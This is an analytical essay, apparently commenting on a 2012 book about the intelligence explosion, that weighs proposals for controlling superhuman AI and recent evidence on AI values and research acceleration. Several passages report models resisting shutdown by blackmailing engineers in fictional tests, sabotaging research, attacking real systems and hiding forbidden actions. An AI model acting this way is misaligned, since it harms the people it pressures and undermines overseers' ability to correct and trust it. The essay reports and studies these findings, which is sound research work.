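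The chapter is inconsistent about how likely this is. Its abstract says that an uncontrolled explosion "could" destroy everything people value, but later it calls human extinction "the default outcome". The four goals support the weaker statement. They give an AI a reason to acquire resources, but an AI with modest aims, or with a strong aversion to harming people, might have better reasons to stop.

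There is now some evidence of such reasoning in AI systems. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reproduce an example in which a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". It then decided to use a man's affair as leverage against him. Self-preservation is the first goal on the chapter's list, and the model pursued it for the reason the chapter gives. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The blackmail shows that the danger is real, but not that every goal-directed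 system would reason this way.

Muehlhauser and Salamon write much less about the benefits of a controlled explosion. They say that curing cancer is ultimately a matter of being smart enough to work out how. This overlooks experiments and clinical trials, which take time however clever the researcher is. Greater intelligence could still bring a cure much sooner, though.

### Proposals for keeping control

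Muehlhauser and Salamon's preferred solution is Friendly AI, an AI with desirable goals that stay stable as it improves itself. They describe those goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. They doubt that anyone knows how to write a good one, because human preferences are complex and a small error could be disastrous. Teaching an AI by reward and punishment may be no easier. Brain emulations and programs produced by artificial evolution may not have a clear "slot" for goals.

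Other researchers suggest restricting an AI by confining it, deterring it, or installing tripwires that shut it down if it behaves dangerously. Muehlhauser and Salamon reply that all these measures pit human intelligence against something smarter. They cite other works on the dangers of an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, but don't describe those dangers themselves. Even a successful restriction might only delay the problem, since another team with weaker safeguards could be close behind.

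Goertzel proposed a worldwide "Nanny AI" to delay the explosion while people decide what kind they want. Muehlhauser and Salamon suspect that building it would require first solving nearly every problem of Friendly AI, including how to specify precise goals and keep them stable. Chalmers worries that a Nanny AI would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so by the time it was ready, a more intelligent ordinary AI would probably exist.

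One footnote is more hopeful about delay and suggests that people might constrain the first self-improving AIs just long enough to develop a Friendly one. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) describes a similar plan, in which people control AIs' motivations and options well enough to use the AIs' labour to make the next generation safe. He argues that even an AI with alien motivations could follow instructions safely where it matters. If so, developers don't need a complete account of human values before they start.

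Muehlhauser and Salamon recommend differential intellectual progress, which means giving risk-reducing research priority over risk-increasing research. Bostrom had proposed in 2002 slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon extend this to theory, including the study of decisions and values, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. They don't say who would enforce the priority, or how to treat research that both reduces and increases risk.

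Safety research can benefit from the more capable AI that the recommendation would have held back. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, and much of the work that Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind has no such test.

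### Hanson's reply

Hanson replies that the problem has little to do with AI. Over the long term, he says, humanity's total capacity has grown, its growth has sped up in a few great jumps, and values have changed faster whenever capacity did. Since lifespans have not become shorter, each person now lives through more change, and older generations increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. Hanson rewrites the chapter's warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and argues that it applies just as well. In his view, it hardly matters whether the descendants are biological, or whether their power comes from intelligence or brute strength.

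Parents have always responded by trying to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson writes that Muehlhauser and Salamon want much more than that, and seem wary even of exact copies of human brains. They want descendants with a transparent design and a clearly defined utility function, and they want progress to slow down until somebody can build them. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism" because it would sacrifice growth in capacity to prevent unwanted changes in values, much as political totalitarians sacrifice economic growth to prevent unwanted political change.

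Hanson doubts the plan is feasible. It would require transparent AI to arrive early and be efficient. Then either every team would have to agree to use good values, or the first team to succeed would have to use them and stop all the others. He also fears the concentration of power this would require, and compares the result to children brainwashed so thoroughly that they can no longer question what they were taught. Still, he concludes that value totalitarianism is worth considering as one possible response.

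Muehlhauser and Salamon briefly answer an earlier version of this argument, which Hanson had made against Chalmers. They write that past conflicts between generations could wipe out particular peoples, whereas this one could end the whole species. Hanson had also suggested that the old could pay the young, by legal contract, to remain loyal. Chalmers replied that humans may have too little to offer a superintelligence, and that it may have no reason to respect their laws. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a forum post that reprints Hanson's comment, answers the charge of brainwashing by arguing that developers who build an unfriendly AI instead of a friendly one have also chosen its values.

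Hanson's reply does not address extinction. Children inherit human brains and grow up among the people they will replace, which limits most conflicts between generations. Whether AI's values will be similarly close to ours is a question of fact, and Hanson assumes an answer when he substitutes "descendants" for "machines." Muehlhauser and Salamon do not answer his point about power. They write that a Friendly AI with enough lead time could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AI, but they don't say who would choose its goals or what would restrain the team that controlled it.

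Gao and Wolitzky's *Training for Alignment* (2026) uses the same economic model for raising children, socialising employees and training AI. A trainer prescribes the learner's behaviour in some situations, and the learner's preferences shift in response and guide its behaviour in all the others. Flexible preferences benefit the trainer if the possible preferences are known and include full agreement with the trainer. Otherwise flexibility can do harm. Training AI may therefore use the same method as raising children without producing the same outcome.

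### How developers shape values in 2026

No leading developer writes a utility function for its models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, is a long prose document that describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. It plays a direct part in training. Anthropic expects that explaining its reasons thoroughly will work better, but warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. In this, Anthropic is closer to the parents Hanson describes than to his value totalitarians.

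Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training a model to behave well is more effective when the examples explain the reasons. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that invited it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise people on their own dilemmas worked as well as training it on 28 times as much text about scenarios like the test, and did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

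So developers can influence a model's values without specifying them exactly, which is more than the chapter led readers to expect, but they don't control the result closely. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of a bad trait from the training data often fails to remove the trait. A model can pick it up from another model's answers even when no single answer clearly displays it.

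The main weakness is in unfamiliar situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December note from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The newest models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes such behaviour harder to catch.

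Current models give each side of the dispute with Hanson some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub judges most of them "pretty well aligned". If evhub had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and an average person would reach on ideal reflection, it would be a close call, and evhub would probably pick Claude. Such a model is much closer to the descendants Hanson describes than to a machine that would use people for their atoms. But a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike any in its training, where today's alignment methods are least reliable. Kutasov and colleagues call aligning superintelligent models an unsolved problem, and say their audits can't yet rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 would choose a catastrophic action in some situation.

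## Whether anything would stop the explosion: Loosemore and Goertzel's seven limits

Good's argument needs each gain in design skill to lead to further gains, and Muehlhauser and Salamon say little about what might prevent this. Loosemore and Goertzel (2012) take up that question in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, another chapter in Part I of the book. They leave aside whether anyone can build human-level AI, and argue that once there is a "seed AGI", a human-level AI able to understand and improve its own design, far more intelligent systems will very likely follow. In their view, the explosion begins when a sufficiently qualified AGI starts work in a research laboratory. An AI with just enough general intelligence to run a household would not qualify, since it might be no use there.

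### How big and how fast

Loosemore and Goertzel use H as a loose unit of general intelligence, with 1H as the human level, and limit their thesis to a rise to 100H or 1,000H. They write that a 1,000H AI scientist could get from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, assuming the whole factor of 1,000 is speed. One day at that speed is 1,000 days of thought, about 2.7 years. Einstein took roughly ten years to get from his first puzzle about light, at sixteen, to special relativity in 1905, so the AI might need nearly four days. Their example is a little generous, but a world with such AIs would still be very unlike ours.

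Loosemore and Goertzel would count even a century-long rise to 1,000H as an explosion of sorts. That is about 7% growth a year, or one doubling per decade, which is much slower than the historical progress of computer chips. They also consider a first doubling that takes five years and one that takes two months. If every later doubling took as long as the first, 1,000H would arrive after 50 years or 20 months respectively. Governments would have time to adapt to the slower rise but hardly any to adapt to the faster one, and their argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

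Peter Bishop, a professional futurist whose reply follows the chapter, complains that it never defines "explosive." He accepts that machines would go on improving after the first AGI, but sees no basis for a claim about the rate. The only known case of one intelligence creating another would be people creating that AGI, which by his count will have taken some 50,000 years. His complaint is fair, because a thesis that allows the explosion to take a century is easier to defend but gives much less cause for alarm.

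Loosemore and Goertzel also count a faster machine as a more intelligent one. For Muehlhauser and Salamon, extra computing power adds optimization power but not intelligence. Faster chips alone could therefore produce an explosion in Loosemore and Goertzel's sense without any increase in what Muehlhauser and Salamon call intelligence.

### Sandberg's list

The seven limits come from the futurist Anders Sandberg, who posted them to an email list in January 2011 and asked which would matter most. He had just attended a workshop on intelligence explosions, where he was struck by how confident some participants were about the speed of self-improvement.

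| Possible limit | The chapter's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | AGI projects would drive the economy, whatever its growth rate had been |
| Investment | Companies and rival states would spare no expense |
| Slow experiments | More intelligent researchers would find faster ways to experiment |
| Software complexity | The AI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware |
| Hardware demands | Expensive hardware would slow only the early stages |
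| Bandwidth | Research divides into separate tasks, and brain signals are slow enough to leave plenty of room for improvement |
| Light-speed delays | Electronics could run 1,000 times as fast as neurons before these mattered |

The two economic answers have held up best. In 2012 investment in AGI was weak, and Loosemore and Goertzel expected an eventual boom like the one that launched the internet in the late 1990s. The boom came before anyone had built a seed AGI. But money can't remove every obstacle. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that a new chip factory costs billions and that manufacturers find it increasingly hard to meet their targets by spending more.

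### Experiments and the argument from coincidence

An AI may think of a better chip or training method very quickly, but it still has to test the idea. Loosemore and Goertzel admit that some experiments may be impossible to speed up. Their main reply is that laboratories complain about the cost and scarcity of good scientists, not about how long physical processes take. If a shortage of scientists holds research back, it would be a strange coincidence if experiments were also already running as fast as possible. Twice as many scientists would surely find some faster methods.

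This shows that experiments could go faster than they do now, but not that they could go a hundred times faster. By the bottleneck arithmetic in Muehlhauser and Salamon's footnote, if waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a project, even instant thought makes the project only ten times as fast. Both limits can apply at once without any coincidence, because a sensible laboratory divides its budget so that an extra pound brings the same benefit whether spent on staff or equipment, and it will then feel short of both. The chapter's forecast that a 1,000H system might deliver a thousand years of science in one year explicitly assumes that the speed of experiments doesn't matter.

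In AI research, this limit is now largely the same as the hardware limit, because most experiments are training runs on large clusters of chips. O'Shei argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026) that engineers who can write code and prepare tests in hours instead of days still have to wait for cluster time and power.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes several ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Another obstacle is that a leading model can take months to train. But if training became 30 times as efficient, developers could use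 part of the gain to cut the training time to a third and the rest to build a larger system. These are good reasons to expect a shortage of chips to slow progress without stopping it, though Forethought acknowledges that the size of the slowdown is still an open question.

### Hard software and the retreat to faster chips

Loosemore and Goertzel expect a seed AGI to improve its own software well beyond what people could manage, partly because it could work directly with programming tools. If the software proved too complex, the AI could instead try to increase its hardware's clock speed a thousandfold.

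Bishop disputes the premise that the AI would understand itself. People don't understand the design of their own minds, and they might build an AGI without understanding its design either. His clearest case is neural networks, which have no program that anyone could read to find out why they reach a judgment. Today's leading systems are neural networks, so his objection applies to them. But developers have improved these systems enormously by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. An AI could do the same, so self-understanding is not the "absolute prerequisite" that the chapter makes it. However, an AI that relies on trial and error needs many experiments, which makes the previous limit more important.

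Falling back on faster hardware has a similar weakness. Faster chips require laboratory work, new factories, materials and energy, so this answer holds only if the answers about experiments and hardware also hold. Thorstad adds that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that engineers can't push much more power through a circuit without overheating it. New materials or designs may solve these problems, but probably not quickly.

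If faster chips can't be relied on, an explosion would depend on software continuing to improve on existing chips. Forethought analyzes this using a number, here called r, which is how many times software doubles in capability each time the total research done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed. Each doubling of the software then also doubles the research workforce, but the next doubling is harder. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

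The table applies this formula to the chapter's thousandfold climb, assuming that the first doubling takes a month and that r stays constant.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

Forethought estimates from past progress that r is roughly 1 to 4. The best-studied case is image recognition, with an estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for solvers for a standard type of logic problem. But researchers made this progress while their computers were improving, and some of their discoveries may have depended on the extra power, so Forethought lowers its estimate to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. A thousandfold gain could then take anywhere from about three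 months to most of a century, according to the formula. Loosemore and Goertzel would call either an explosion, but only the fast end matches what most people mean by the word. In reality, r must also fall as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run, and nobody knows how far off that point is.

Thorstad thinks progress will slow well before then, because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, and only a huge increase in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Thorstad's argument is a more general form of the worry behind Plebe and Perconti's slowdown hypothesis. He also finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis too thin. Chalmers compares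 Alan Turing with an average person, a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful.

The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they appear. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, while an 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four. That puts r at about 5, in line with Forethought's own estimates for hardware and far above the threshold of 1, even though each new improvement took more work than the last. Falling productivity per researcher is therefore compatible with an explosion if the workforce grows fast enough, and AI researchers could multiply much faster than people can train. But chips also need factories, which take years to build however many researchers there are.

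The hypothesis Thorstad attacks is also more ambitious than the chapter's thesis, because it requires a long period of accelerating growth. He cites Loosemore and Goertzel for how far that growth must go, but their century-long climb needs no acceleration. His objections count heavily against confidence in a very fast explosion and much less against a slow one.

### Hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light

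Loosemore and Goertzel thought that a massive effort might produce hundreds of world-class supercomputers within a couple of years, but probably not a million. If a seed AGI needed a supercomputer like that to run, it could not make many copies of itself at first. Language models have made this less of a problem, because training one takes far more computing power than running it. According to Forethought, the hardware that trained a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. The first AI able to match expert researchers might need much more computing power to run, though. If it needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

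It is also unclear how much extra hardware would increase intelligence. Thorstad cites a survey of tasks such as chess, protein folding and weather forecasting, in which exponential growth in computing power led only to linear gains in performance. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Loosemore and Goertzel avoid the problem by counting speed as intelligence, but a machine that thinks ordinary thoughts 1,000 times as fast may still miss things that a better thinker would notice.

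Bandwidth and light-speed delays look least likely to stop a climb to 1,000H. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that one AI's working memory might be hard to enlarge if every part had to connect to every other. But a machine built like a brain would exchange signals only about once a millisecond, so there is a lot of room to speed it up. At 1,000 times that rate, light would travel 300 metres between signals, enough to cross a large building. At a million times the rate, it would travel only 30 centimetres, and delays would seriously constrain the design.

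### How much confidence the argument allows

Early in the chapter, Loosemore and Goertzel warn that too many factors interact for any reliable conclusion, and they call this uncertainty "irreducible". Yet they close by saying that the step from seed AGI to explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". Their seven answers don't justify this added confidence. If each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all seven were right would be 48%. The true figure may be higher, because the answers are partly linked and some failures would only delay the explosion. But Sandberg said that many more limits could be added to his list. Experts at a July 2025 workshop on automating AI research still disagreed about the likelihood of a dramatic speed-up, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

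Other contributors to the book were much more doubtful. In February 2009, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired a panel of leading researchers at Asilomar, California, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In their interim report, they describe overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control, and suggest telling the public that such outcomes are unlikely. The report doesn't give the panel's reasons, so it records expert opinion at the time but adds little to the argument. The panel did support research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

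In one of the two printed replies, Itamar Arel attributes the panel's attitude to disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warns that one could still come soon. He mentions deep learning as a promising niche, and it has since become the basis of every leading AI system. Vinge's reply is friendlier. He agrees with the panel that better collaboration tools are valuable, and considers them the most important way to secure a good outcome.

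Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, make the harsher charge that people who expect the singularity within a century believe in it on faith. They argue that a reasonable belief in such a distant and momentous event needs either direct observation or a valid argument from premises that are at least probable. In Chalmers's version of Good's argument, people create human-level AI, which creates something better, which creates superintelligence. This argument is valid, but they don't think its premises are probable. They object that human minds might perform computations that no ordinary computer can, and that the machines of 2012 could not converse as well as a toddler or write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. They also object that believers had never explained how superhuman intelligence would differ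 from human intelligence.

Vinge replies that pure deduction isn't much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to work with a range of scenarios and watch for signs of each. To address the missing difference, he asks readers to imagine a machine that can pass for human in conversation, then imagine it running much faster. He calls this "weak superhumanity", which is close to what Loosemore and Goertzel have in mind. Michael Anissimov answers the point about human minds by arguing that most cognitive scientists regard thinking as a set of processes that an ordinary computer could carry out.

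Evidence since 2012 counts against Bringsjord and colleagues, because language models now hold fluent conversations and write programs far harder than the ones in their example. Their question about the nature of superhuman intelligence has held up better. They dismiss mere speed as trivial, but Loosemore and Goertzel rely on it whenever deeper thinking looks hard to achieve.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

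By Loosemore and Goertzel's definition, the explosion has not begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that such an AI is not inevitable. Loosemore and Goertzel expected only "growth as usual" until an AI could do this, because the speed of human thought would still limit research, but AI research already seems to be speeding up.

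A small team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's best estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

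These results bear on three of the seven limits. AI is helping people improve AI software, so software complexity has not prevented the loop from starting. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which suggests that neither experiments nor hardware had yet become a hard limit. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so the assessment doesn't test whether research can speed up while the supply of chips stays the same, which is the case that worries O'Shei and Forethought.

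Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. These are the METR findings that count most against Sandberg's limits, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details about bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers.

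Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold, though the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

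Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations can fail badly. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued. METR's estimate covers one company, about a year of progress and tasks with clear answers. It is good evidence that AI can double the pace of AI research while people still direct the work, but chip supply and the speed of experiments would constrain a hundredfold increase far more.
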